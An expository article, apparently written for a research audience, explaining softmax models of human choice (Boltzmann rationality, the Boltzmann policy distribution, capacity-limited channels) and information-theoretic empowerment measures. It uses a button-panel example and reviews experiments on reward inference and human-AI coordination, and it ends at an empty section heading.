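# Noise, Habit or Limited Capacity: Softmax Models of Human Choice and the Options an Empowering Assistant Preserves

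## Softmax choice, channels and empowerment

A softmax model of choice describes a person who picks better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. AI researchers use such models to predict what people will do and to design software that helps them. Some of that software aims to increase human empowerment, which is roughly the range of things a person can bring about. Inconsistent human choices are a practical problem for an assistant with this aim. Suppose a person has a panel of buttons with different functions, such as starting the kettle, opening the blinds or calling a neighbour, and sometimes presses the wrong one. The assistant can remove buttons, but it must decide which to leave without knowing what the person wants today.

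Each extra button lets a person reach one more outcome but also gives them one more wrong button to press. Weighing the gain against the loss requires an estimate of how often people press the wrong button, which the softmax rule provides using a single adjustable number. Whether the extra button helps may also depend on why people make these errors. They can press the wrong button by accident, out of habit, or because they see no point in looking closely when little is at stake.

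### The softmax rule

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, write it as a mapping from states of the world to probability distributions over actions. Some policies are entirely predictable (always press the kettle button at seven), while others leave something to chance. The softmax rule produces policies that leave something to chance. It starts from the value U of each option to the person and gives every option a probability proportional to the exponential of that value times a constant, β:

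P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b)), where the sum runs over all available options b.

Suppose a person chooses between two buttons, one worth 1 to them and the other worth 0. If β = 1, the exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so the person presses the better button with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73 and the worse one with probability 0.27. At β = 0 the values have no effect, and the person presses each button with probability 0.5. At β = 3 the person presses the better button with probability 0.95.

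The constant β is called the inverse temperature. The name comes from thermodynamics, but as Bhandari (2026) points out in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, only the mathematical form is borrowed, and β does not refer to a literal temperature. The rule depends only on differences in value, so adding 10 to the value of both buttons does not change the choice probabilities. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β, so a figure for β means little unless the scale of the values is known.

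The number of options matters too, because each worthless button takes its own small share of the presses. When one button is worth 1 and the other k − 1 are worth 0, the chance of pressing the right one is exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1):

| β | 2 buttons | 4 buttons | 10 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

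A person with β = 3 is therefore quite dependable with two buttons and wrong almost a third of the time with ten.

Bhandari uses a slightly more general rule, which multiplies each exponential by the option's probability under a default policy, meaning what the person does before processing any information about the case at hand. When β is near zero, the person follows the default, and when β is very large, they almost always pick the best option, as in the ordinary rule. If the default gives every option the same probability, the two rules are identical. Liu and Gershman (2025) make the same point about their own closely related model in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*.

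### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Researchers have used measures from information theory to quantify how much a panel of buttons allows a person to do. Shannon founded this field in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to study how messages get through noisy lines. In this theory, a channel is anything that takes an input and returns an output that may depend only loosely on that input.

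Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. For outcomes with probabilities p, the formula is −Σ p log₂ p, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair choice among four things has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since one can mostly guess the result. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.)

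Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a panel has two buttons, two lamps and a loose wire, so that each press lights the matching lamp with probability 0.9 and the other lamp otherwise. If a person uses both buttons equally often, an observer who sees only the lamps starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each press and has 0.47 bits left after seeing a lamp, so the lamp carries 0.53 bits. If the person instead presses the left button nine times in ten, the lamp carries only 0.21 bits, even though the wiring is the same, because the observer could have guessed most of the presses without it.

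Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs could achieve, so unlike mutual information itself, it depends only on the panel's wiring and not on how people use it. For the panel with the loose wire, capacity is 0.53 bits, which the person reaches by using the buttons equally.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) used channel capacity to measure control. They wanted a utility function that a designer would not have to tailor to every creature and task. They observed that a bacterium with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher social rank and a person with more money all have more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

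Counting available actions is a crude version of the idea, because two actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to several. Klyubin and colleagues instead treat the agent's actions as the message sent and what the agent later perceives as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′),

where A is the action (or a sequence of n actions), S′ is the later reading of the agent's sensors, I is mutual information, and the maximum runs over every possible way of choosing actions. What counts as a different result depends on the receiving end. Turning a page with the left hand or with the right produces one result for an agent that sees only the page, but two for an agent that also feels its hands. Research on AI assistants usually puts the later state of the world at the receiving end in place of the agent's own sensors.

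When every button works without fail, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes one press can produce. Eight buttons with eight different effects give 3 bits. If two of the eight do the same thing, seven effects remain and the capacity drops to about 2.8 bits. If none of the buttons does anything, the capacity is zero.

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment concerns potential actions rather than actual ones, as Salge, Glackin and Polani stress in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). The calculation assumes a controller free to act in any way. The pattern of presses that achieves the capacity is used only to score the panel, and no one has to press the buttons that way. A careful person and a careless one who face the same working panel therefore have the same empowerment.

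### Goal-attainment power

Empowerment also leaves out what the person might want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant can either enable seven switches that serve none of the person's four possible goals, or freeze the switches and let the person reach any of the four with certainty. Over three time steps, the person's empowerment is 9 bits with the switches enabled and 3.7 bits with them frozen.

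The measure that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose starts from goals. A goal, for them, is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they wanted. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person attains it if they pursue it. (In the full version C also shrinks with delay, which makes no difference when a single press settles the matter.) Goal-attainment power is then

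I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

with the sum running over all the possible goals. The exponent ζ, the reliability exponent, is greater than 1. The letter I is Heitzig and Potham's and has nothing to do with the I of mutual information.

If a person can attain any of k goals with certainty, each C(g) equals 1 and remains 1 when raised to any power. The sum is therefore k, and the person's goal-attainment power is log₂ k bits. Goal-attainment power and empowerment agree when the panel's wiring is perfect and the user never misses.

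Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms, and most of its parts meet recognisable requirements. Relabelling the goals must not change the result, and neither must adding a goal that the person cannot reach, so the formula uses a plain sum in which unreachable goals contribute zero. The logarithm comes from a requirement that power add up across unrelated situations. For example, someone who can reliably reach any one of four goals in the kitchen and any one of eight in the study can bring about 32 combinations. That is 5 bits of power, the sum of 2 bits in the kitchen and 3 in the study.

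The exponent ζ reflects a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can get the first of two things for certain but never the second, while another person has an even chance of getting whichever one they pursue. With ζ = 1, both sums are 1 and the two people have equal power. With ζ = 2, the first person's sum is still 1, or 0 bits, but the second's is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, or −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham require power to increase when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which rules out ζ = 1.

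The axioms do not determine how far above 1 the exponent ζ should be. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly for symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone determines the outcome, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is the negative of full power when ζ = 2. A designer who cared less about reliability could use 1.5 without violating any of the axioms.

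Negative power may look odd. Heitzig and Potham's general framework avoids it for an individual by requiring that every state of the world, including the present one, satisfy some possible goal. Simple examples in which the person has attained no goal before the first press don't meet this requirement.

### The button panel

The panel has k buttons, and each one delivers a different goal without fail. The person holds one of these k goals and presses once. The matching button is worth 1 to them and every other button 0. The assistant chooses k. It knows what each button does and has a model of how a person with a given goal would press, but it does not know which goal this person holds. Heitzig and Potham use the same arrangement to study menus, but their assistant does not even form a guess about the goal. It works out how likely the person would be to attain each possible goal if they held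 it, and enters these probabilities into the sum.

If the person follows the softmax rule, C(g) is the probability in the table above. With four buttons, β = 3 and ζ = 2, the person succeeds 87% of the time and has 1.6 bits of goal-attainment power, compared with 2 bits of empowerment. If β is 1 instead, going from two buttons to four raises empowerment from 1 bit to 2 but lowers goal-attainment power from 0.10 bits to −0.15.

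On this panel, the person turns a goal into a press, and the panel turns the press into a delivery. Empowerment is the channel capacity of the second step. The wrong presses all arise in the first step, which can also be treated as a channel. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, treat policies in general this way, with the situation as input and the action as output, and use the mutual information between the two to measure how much a person's choices depend on the situation. With two buttons, two equally likely goals and β = 1, a press carries only 0.16 bits of information about the goal, while the delivery carries a full bit about the press.

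Liu and Gershman tested people on a task similar to the panel. They showed participants one of six images at a time and gave them seven keys and a deadline of two seconds, one second or half a second. Six of the keys were each the best response to one image, and the seventh gave a small reward whatever the image. Unlike the assistant, which cannot see the person's goal, the experimenters could see which image the participant was responding to.

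### Three readings of a wrong press

Several models of a person can explain a single wrong press. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person aims for the best option but deviates from it at random, independently each time, with probabilities given by the softmax rule. Under the Boltzmann policy distribution, which Laidlaw and Dragan introduced, the softmax applies to whole policies, so a person's deviations persist and an observer can learn them. Under the capacity-limited channel model, the person turns goals or situations into actions through a channel that carries limited information, and uses that channel as well as possible. The softmax rule then follows from a penalty on information, and β sets what *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes as the exchange rate between information and utility.

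## Randomness as error: Boltzmann rationality

Researchers who build robots to work alongside people use Boltzmann rationality to predict what a person will do next and to infer what they wanted from what they did. Early methods for inferring goals assumed that people act optimally, so a single clumsy move could rule out the person's actual goal. Boltzmann rationality allows for clumsy moves by treating them as random errors.

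### From Luce's axiom to shared control

The softmax rule comes from psychology, where Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. In the version in *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), each option has a positive strength, and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. This becomes the softmax rule if the strength is the exponential of the option's value. The odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. At β = 1, a person is 2.72 times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one, whether the panel has two buttons or ten.

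A second derivation shows more literally how error could produce the softmax rule. Suppose each time a person chooses, a random disturbance is added to each option's value, and the person takes whichever option looks best. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the choices follow the softmax rule exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this construction for people who compare two answers from a language model.

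The rule entered AI through inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring the reward someone was pursuing from their behaviour. Several groups arrived at the same model around 2007 and 2008 for different reasons, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. One group, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), modelled how drivers choose routes in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many probability distributions over routes can match what drivers do on average, such as how much motorway they use. The maximum-entropy principle selects the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible, which gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the group trained such a model on over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers.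 They used it to infer a driver's next turn, route to a known destination, and destination from a partly completed route.

A robot that shares control with a person also needs to infer a destination from half a journey. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who steer a robot arm with a joystick, a set-up meant for users with motor impairments. The robot keeps a probability for each object the user might be reaching for. After every joystick movement, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a softmax user with that goal would make the movement, then rescales the results to sum to one. The softmax user is more likely to make movements that bring the arm closer to the goal with little effort. Once the robot's confidence in one goal passes a threshold (0.6 in the paper's example), the robot takes more control as the arm gets close to that goal.

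### Why past actions drop out

For a task with many steps, the options are whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. The model gives a trajectory τ the probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)),

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and the sum runs over all the steps. Laidlaw and Dragan also discount later rewards, which does not affect the argument here.

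Suppose a person is halfway through the task. The total reward is what they have collected so far plus what is still to come, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so each way of finishing has a weight of

exp(β · past reward) × exp(β · future reward).

The first factor is the same for every continuation. The probability of the next action is the total weight of the continuations that begin with it divided by the total weight of all continuations, so the first factor cancels. The probability therefore depends on the current state and the rewards ahead, but not on how the person got there. The same holds when chance affects the outcomes of actions. Laidlaw and Dragan, drawing on 2010 work by Ziebart and colleagues, describe the person in that case as following one fixed policy that depends only on the current state.

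In the button panel example, the model oddly predicts the same chance of a mistake however often the person has already made it. If a person known to want the kettle has four buttons and a β of 3, the model puts the chance of their opening the blinds by mistake four mornings in a row at about 3.5 in a million. Even after such a run, it puts the chance of their pressing the blinds button on the fifth morning at 4%, the same as on the first.

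The cancellation only works if the assistant knows the reward. Otherwise, past presses are its main evidence of what the person wants. If the four goals are equally likely at first and the person keeps the same goal, n presses of one button raise the probability of the matching goal to exp(nβ) / (exp(nβ) + 3). Three presses by someone with β = 1 therefore provide as much evidence as one press by someone with β = 3.

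### What the model buys

The main attraction of Boltzmann rationality is that it needs little data. Imitation learning, which trains a system to copy recorded behaviour, requires many recordings of people in the setting where the robot will work. With Boltzmann rationality, the designer supplies a reward, or infers a simple one from a few examples, and the formula predicts behaviour even in settings where nobody has been observed. Laidlaw and Dragan, who propose to replace the model, acknowledge that it has made assistance possible using data from only a single task.

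The Boltzmann model is also easy to compute with. Given the reward, every action is an independent draw, so the probability of a long record of actions is a product of softmax terms. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still start from what they call the standard Boltzmann rationality model. They use it to estimate a full probability distribution over possible rewards, including for two Atari games where their method's only view of the game is raw pixels.

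The same formula covers several kinds of human input. A demonstration is a series of choices among actions, a comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and pressing an emergency stop is a choice of when to end a trajectory. A robot can therefore combine all three and work out which to ask for next.

Finally, the model makes serious errors rare. With two buttons and β = 3, a person picks the worse one 18% of the time if it is worth 0.5 less, 5% if it is worth 1 less, and 0.25% if it is worth 2 less. A fixed error rate would make all three mistakes equally likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an alternative in which people follow the softmax rule 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. In a choice between two options, such a person would be wrong at least 5% of the time, however much worse the other option was. That rate may suit stray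 clicks, but few people make dangerous mistakes, such as stepping in front of a car, that often.

### The cost of a wrong β

All of this depends on β, which many researchers set to 1. The table shows how an assistant's belief about a person's goal, after one press on a four-button panel, varies with the β it assumes.

| Assumed β | Belief in the true goal after a correct press | After a wrong press |
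|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.007 |

If the person's real β is 1, they press the right button only 48% of the time. An assistant that assumes β is 5 will be 98% sure of its guess after the first press, but the guess will be wrong more than half the time. If the threshold for taking control is 0.6, this assistant will take over after the first press, while one with the correct β would wait.

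Ghosal and colleagues proved general versions of this. If a person never errs, the true reward is always among the best explanations of their choices, whatever β the robot assumes, so guessing low does little harm. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the model's probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks at least exponentially as the assumed β grows. A robot that assumes too high a β will therefore distort its estimate of the person's goals to explain their mistakes.

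They also measured the damage in simulation. A simulated person moved around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the robot had to learn how much the person valued each colour. It first estimated β from a calibration phase with four known rewards and five pieces of feedback on each, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward. The result was scored by regret, where 0 means the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true one and 1 means it does no better than random. When the person was very noisy, the fitted β gave clearly lower regret than the default of 1, and nearly as low as the true β. When the default was too low, it raised regret only slightly.

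Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and those who cared mostly about the most intense moments. For people with both biases, an appendix to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports average regret of 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In some of the failures, every candidate reward explained the biased behaviour about equally well, and no choice of β could identify the right one.

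The study with real people had only seven participants, who each worked through five reward functions. The interface was designed to make demonstrations hard to give. It ran at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if the participant did nothing. Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants made almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Assuming a low β is not a safe fallback for that choice, because the right choice depends on which kind of feedback the person is good at.

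Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with simulated experts and a different algorithm. When the learner had few demonstrations, it did best if it assumed less rationality than the expert had.

### Near-duplicate options

Luce's axiom gives implausible predictions when some options are nearly the same. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both routes are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right that hardly differ from the existing one lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, though the decision has barely changed.

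Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 77 participants. In the group that saw one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same left route and three similar ones on the right. The softmax rule predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. The researchers' alternative model, LESS, divides each route's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar routes there are. It predicted 47.5%, which was not significantly different from the observed 41%.

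The correction can also make inferences less steady. In one experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers checked how much the inferred preferences changed when they compared the demonstrations with different random samples of alternative movements. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave steadier estimates from a single demonstration, though in one of these the advantage disappeared with samples of 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the ordinary softmax model was steadier. Neither result shows which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

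Whether duplicate buttons on the panel matter depends on how people make mistakes. If people first choose a function and then look for its button, a second kettle button should hardly affect someone who wants the blinds. If their fingers land on the wrong button at random, the second kettle button is one more wrong target, and it is correct to count it, as the softmax rule does.

### Errors that serve no purpose

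A researcher can use the softmax rule to predict behaviour without a view on why people fail to choose the best option, but someone designing an assistant to make people better off needs one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as an inability to optimise the true reward, and distinguishes it from learning and exploration.

In this noise reading, the person gains nothing from choosing anything other than the best option. With four buttons and β = 3, they get an average of 0.87 per press instead of 1. If larger buttons or a steadier hand removed the errors, the person would gain the missing 0.13 and give up nothing.

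That is a strong assumption, because some apparent errors are useful. A person may press an unfamiliar button to find out what it does, or exaggerate a movement so that a robot understands them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) starts with a softmax human who acts as if alone, then adds one who also values an action for the help it prompts from the robot. An observer who used only the first model would count some of the second person's best moves as mistakes. Heitzig and Potham let β cover a mixture of causes, including exploration, clumsy execution and missing information, and suggest combining the softmax policy with a separate habitual one. Their β summarizes these causes conveniently, but it doesn't show how much of the variation in a person's choices they would be better off without.

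### Criticisms and repairs

Most of the recent alternatives keep the softmax rule and change what goes into it. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single constant β with a function β(s), so the model can describe someone who is reliable in familiar situations and erratic in strange ones. The idea is plausible, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data and showed only that the method recovered known parameters in a toy grid. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) lets β change over time instead. When a pedestrian stops behaving as expected, the estimate of β can fall, and the robot then allows for a wider range of movements.

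Other critics object that the trajectory formula adds up rewards to the end of the task, while people look only some way ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, combined policies with different planning horizons and let the mixture depend on the situation. This raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% in a simulated road-crossing task with 52 participants, and from 63% to 72% in a driving task with 47 participants. Part of what the standard model had treated as randomness was therefore predictable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives each person their own mistaken view of the reward, separate from β. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) models the user by how many steps of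 reasoning they apply to the interaction, which the robot estimates as they work together.

The softmax rule also matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers from those comparisons. The usual formula for the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, is the softmax rule with two options. It cannot represent someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences contain such cycles.

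Defenders of the softmax model can reply that independent errors average out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons in which simulated softmax noise had flipped about a third of the labels. The trend seen with clean labels persisted, though with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that more data would tighten it. However, the noise in this test came from the same softmax model that is in question.

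Errors that lean in one direction don't average out. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) built training data in which three out of four labels favoured an answer showing a known cognitive bias. Any fixed β above zero implies that people choose the better of two answers more than half the time, so a reward model trained on such data will score the biased answer higher. Language models trained with fixed β values from 0.1 to 1 gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to estimate how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the labels rated more likely to do so. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before any training on this data.

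This repair depends on how well the judge detects bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected at least 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β result, but it hardly changed for the four types on which the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since a machine is discounting what people said they preferred. They answer that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. In their method, β measures how far to trust a particular label, and low values mark errors with a known direction.

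Laidlaw and Dragan object that people's deviations persist. In some environments they studied, Boltzmann rationality predicted human actions no better than a random baseline. Adjusting β cannot fix this, because the cancellation in the trajectory formula holds for every β.

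## Deviation as habit: the Boltzmann policy distribution

Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate their objection with a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the commuter has taken route A for the last four days. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each choice of A as an independent error. Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), predicts route A.

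The BPD assumes that people tend to do the same thing in the same situation, and similar things in similar situations. Laidlaw and Dragan cite behavioural psychology in support, and list biases, muscle memory and limited computational resources as possible causes. Letting β vary from state to state, as Lerner does, would not capture this consistency, because each error would still be independent of the others.

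### A softmax over whole policies

The BPD keeps the exponential of the softmax rule and applies it to policies instead of trajectories:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that a person following policy π can expect, with later rewards discounted. In this model a person draws a policy once and then acts on it throughout.

An observer who knows the reward can use this distribution as a starting estimate of the person's policy. After each action, the observer multiplies the probability of every policy by the chance that the policy gave to that action, then rescales. The prediction for the next action is an average over all policies, weighted by their updated probabilities:

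P(a | history) = ∫ π(a | s) · p(π | history) dπ.

Suppose a person wants the kettle and has four buttons, and only four policies, or habits, exist. Each habit favours a different button, which the person presses 90% of the time, pressing each of the others 3.3% of the time. With β = 3 and J as the expected payoff of one press, the kettle habit starts with a probability of 82% and each of the other habits with 6%. A press of the blinds button is 27 times as likely under the blinds habit as under the kettle habit, so one such press raises the probability of the blinds habit to 64%, and a second raises it to 98%. The predicted chance that the next press opens the blinds rises from 9% to 58% and then to 88%.

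*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) uses the same distribution to plan rather than to model people, and restricts it to deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state. Two of its examples show where a softmax over policies differs from one over actions. If a person chooses only once, the two give identical probabilities, so we can't tell from one press on the panel whether it was a habit or a slip. They differ when the same choice can recur. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the other gives no reward and leads back to the same choice half the time. With β = 1, the softmax over policies gives the rewarded action a probability of 0.73, while the softmax over actions, which draws a new action on every visit, gives it 0.55. Someone with a policy of delaying delays on every visit and never gets the reward. Someone who draws a new action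 each time loses less by delaying, because they may still take the reward if the choice recurs, and the formula also adds value for varied choices.

### The base measure and its concentration

The BPD formula multiplies a starting weight for each policy. These weights, called the base measure, describe how people would behave if rewards made no difference. For this measure, Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution in every state. Each draw from a Dirichlet distribution gives the person's probabilities of taking each action, which sum to one.

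The concentration parameter α controls how even those chances are. At α = 1, every mixture of actions is equally likely. Below 1, most draws put nearly all the probability on a single action, so most people behave almost deterministically, but different people favour different actions. Well above 1, most draws are close to an even mixture, so most people choose almost uniformly at random.

The table gives the full model's probability that the next press by the person who wants the kettle opens the blinds. There are four buttons, β = 3, and J is again the payoff of one press.

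| Blinds presses so far | Boltzmann rationality | BPD, α = 1 | BPD, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

Before the first press, the BPD assigns mistakes a higher probability than Boltzmann rationality does, because its base measure includes many people who press fairly randomly. With α = 0.2, one wrong press makes another more likely than not. With α = 1, the prediction changes more slowly, because the wrong press could easily have come from someone with no fixed habit.

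Laidlaw and Dragan found the same pattern in the cooking game they used for their main experiments. Under the BPD, actions at one time carried information about actions at another, and they carried more at α = 0.2 than at α = 1. The BPD with α = 0.2, which they used for most of their work, also predicted real players better than the BPD with α = 1 in all three kitchens they tried. They take this as support for the assumption that people are consistent.

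### Computing the distribution

The BPD is easy to work out on a panel with one state. In a game with thousands of states, a policy is a long list of probabilities, and no computer can go through all the possible lists, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with neural networks.

The method begins with a policy network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, and returns the probability of each action. Keeping the latent vector fixed for a whole game gives one consistent player, and drawing a new one gives a different player. For the cooking game, the vector had 1,000 numbers.

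The network then has to produce players in the proportions that the BPD requires. Laidlaw and Dragan train it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This is equivalent to maximising

E[β · J(π)] + H,

where H is the entropy of the distribution over policies. The first term rewards players who score well, and the second rewards variety among them. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can improve the first term, but nobody knows how to calculate the entropy of such a complicated distribution directly.

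They avoid this problem by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the policy network's policies from policies drawn at random from the base measure. The discriminator gives each policy a score d(π). If it is perfectly trained, this score is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability under the policy network to its probability under the base measure. The average score over the policy network's policies then equals minus the entropy, apart from a constant, so the policy network can maximise β · J(π) − d(π) instead. If it started producing the same policy every time, the discriminator would easily recognise that policy and the penalty d(π) would grow.

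Training was somewhat unstable, as it often is when two networks compete. The discriminator classified each policy from only ten states and actions, because with more it could separate the two groups too easily.

To predict a real person's next action, the observer must also work out which latent vectors fit what the person has done so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods. The first approximates the updated distribution by treating each of the 1,000 numbers as independent, which is slow and ignores any connection between them. In the second, they drew 50,000 policies from the BPD, had each one play a game, and trained a transformer (a network that reads sequences) to predict the next action from everything before it. The transformer learns to update its predictions without calculating which policies are likely. None of these steps uses recordings of people.

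### Predicting simulated and real people

In the first experiment, simulated people on a small grid had to walk around an obstacle to an apple tree, pick an apple and carry it back to a basket. Each person had a usual direction for the way out and one for the way back, and a consistency between 0.5 and 1. At 1 they always took their usual direction, and at 0.5 they chose at random each time.

Laidlaw and Dragan scored the predictions by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to what the person did, so lower scores are better. The BPD did especially well with the most consistent people, but it also beat Boltzmann rationality with those who chose at random. The simulated walkers never turned back halfway. Boltzmann rationality kept assigning some probability to their turning back, while the BPD learned from their earlier steps that they wouldn't, so part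 of its advantage on this grid did not depend on the walkers having a preferred direction.

The main test used Overcooked, a game in which two players put onions in pots and deliver the soup. Carroll and colleagues had recorded pairs of people playing it for about three minutes at a time. For three kitchens (Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination), Laidlaw and Dragan predicted each player's next action from the game so far. They compared the BPD with Boltzmann rationality, with a policy trained to play well with a copy of itself, and with behaviour cloning, which was trained to imitate the players in a separate set of recordings.

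In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality and the self-trained policy predicted no better than a uniform guess among the game's six actions, which has a cross-entropy of ln 6, or 1.79. The BPD with the transformer predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning, without using any recordings of people. It adapted to players' quirks within a single game. When a player kept making the same poor move in the same state, the BPD began to predict it, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a different move.

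An appendix to the paper makes the comparison with random guessing less striking. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, so any model that kept predicting "stay" would score well. Laidlaw and Dragan tested a version of their method that used no information about the reward and only updated over random policies. It seemed to predict about as well as the BPD, but it did poorly once they removed the "stay" actions. Boltzmann rationality improved after the removal, although the BPD and behaviour cloning still did better.

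The pauses may not be habits. A three-minute game has around 1,200 steps, or nearly seven a second, so a player who presses fewer than three keys a second does nothing on most steps. A model without reaction times will fail to predict those pauses whether or not people have persistent quirks. The results that exclude "stay" actions are therefore better evidence for habit, and in them the BPD's lead over Boltzmann rationality is smaller.

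The choice of β also leaves some doubt. Laidlaw and Dragan set it to 10 for both models because the modelled players scored almost nothing at lower values, and did not fit it to the recorded players. Fitting β could have improved the predictions of Boltzmann rationality, but it could not have made them depend on a player's earlier moves.

### Cooking with a simulated partner

Laidlaw and Dragan also tested whether a better model of people produces a better teammate. They trained artificial cooks with simulated people whose behaviour followed either Boltzmann rationality or the BPD. They paired each cook with a "human proxy", a policy that imitates recorded players, for 1,000 games from each arrangement of starting positions. The cooks trained with the BPD scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens. Their scores came close to those of cooks trained with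 a behaviour-cloned partner but did not always match them, for example in Forced Coordination.

If the BPD helps because it tracks a partner's habits, a cook that remembers its partner's past actions should do better than one that sees only the current state. Laidlaw and Dragan trained both kinds and found little difference. They suggest that cooks with memory may be hard to train. Whatever the cause, the cooks without memory got most of the benefit from practising with a wide variety of partners, which didn't require recognising any individual's habits.

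The proxy may have hidden some of the value of memory. It was a single policy that looked only at the current state and had learned from several people's games. If half of those people always went left around a counter and half always went right, the policy would go left or right at random each time. Imitating them as a group replaces their habits with noise, so a cook with memory would have less to learn from watching. Carroll and colleagues had found that scores with a proxy like this correlated with scores with real people, but that does not show that the proxy's errors persist as real people's do.

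The choice of kitchen may also matter. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) found distinct clusters of partner play-styles in Forced Coordination but more uniform behaviour in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, probably because those kitchens demand less coordination. A cook would have little reason to remember a partner's style if all partners played alike. This cannot be the whole explanation, because memory made little difference in Forced Coordination either.

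### Later tests and rivals

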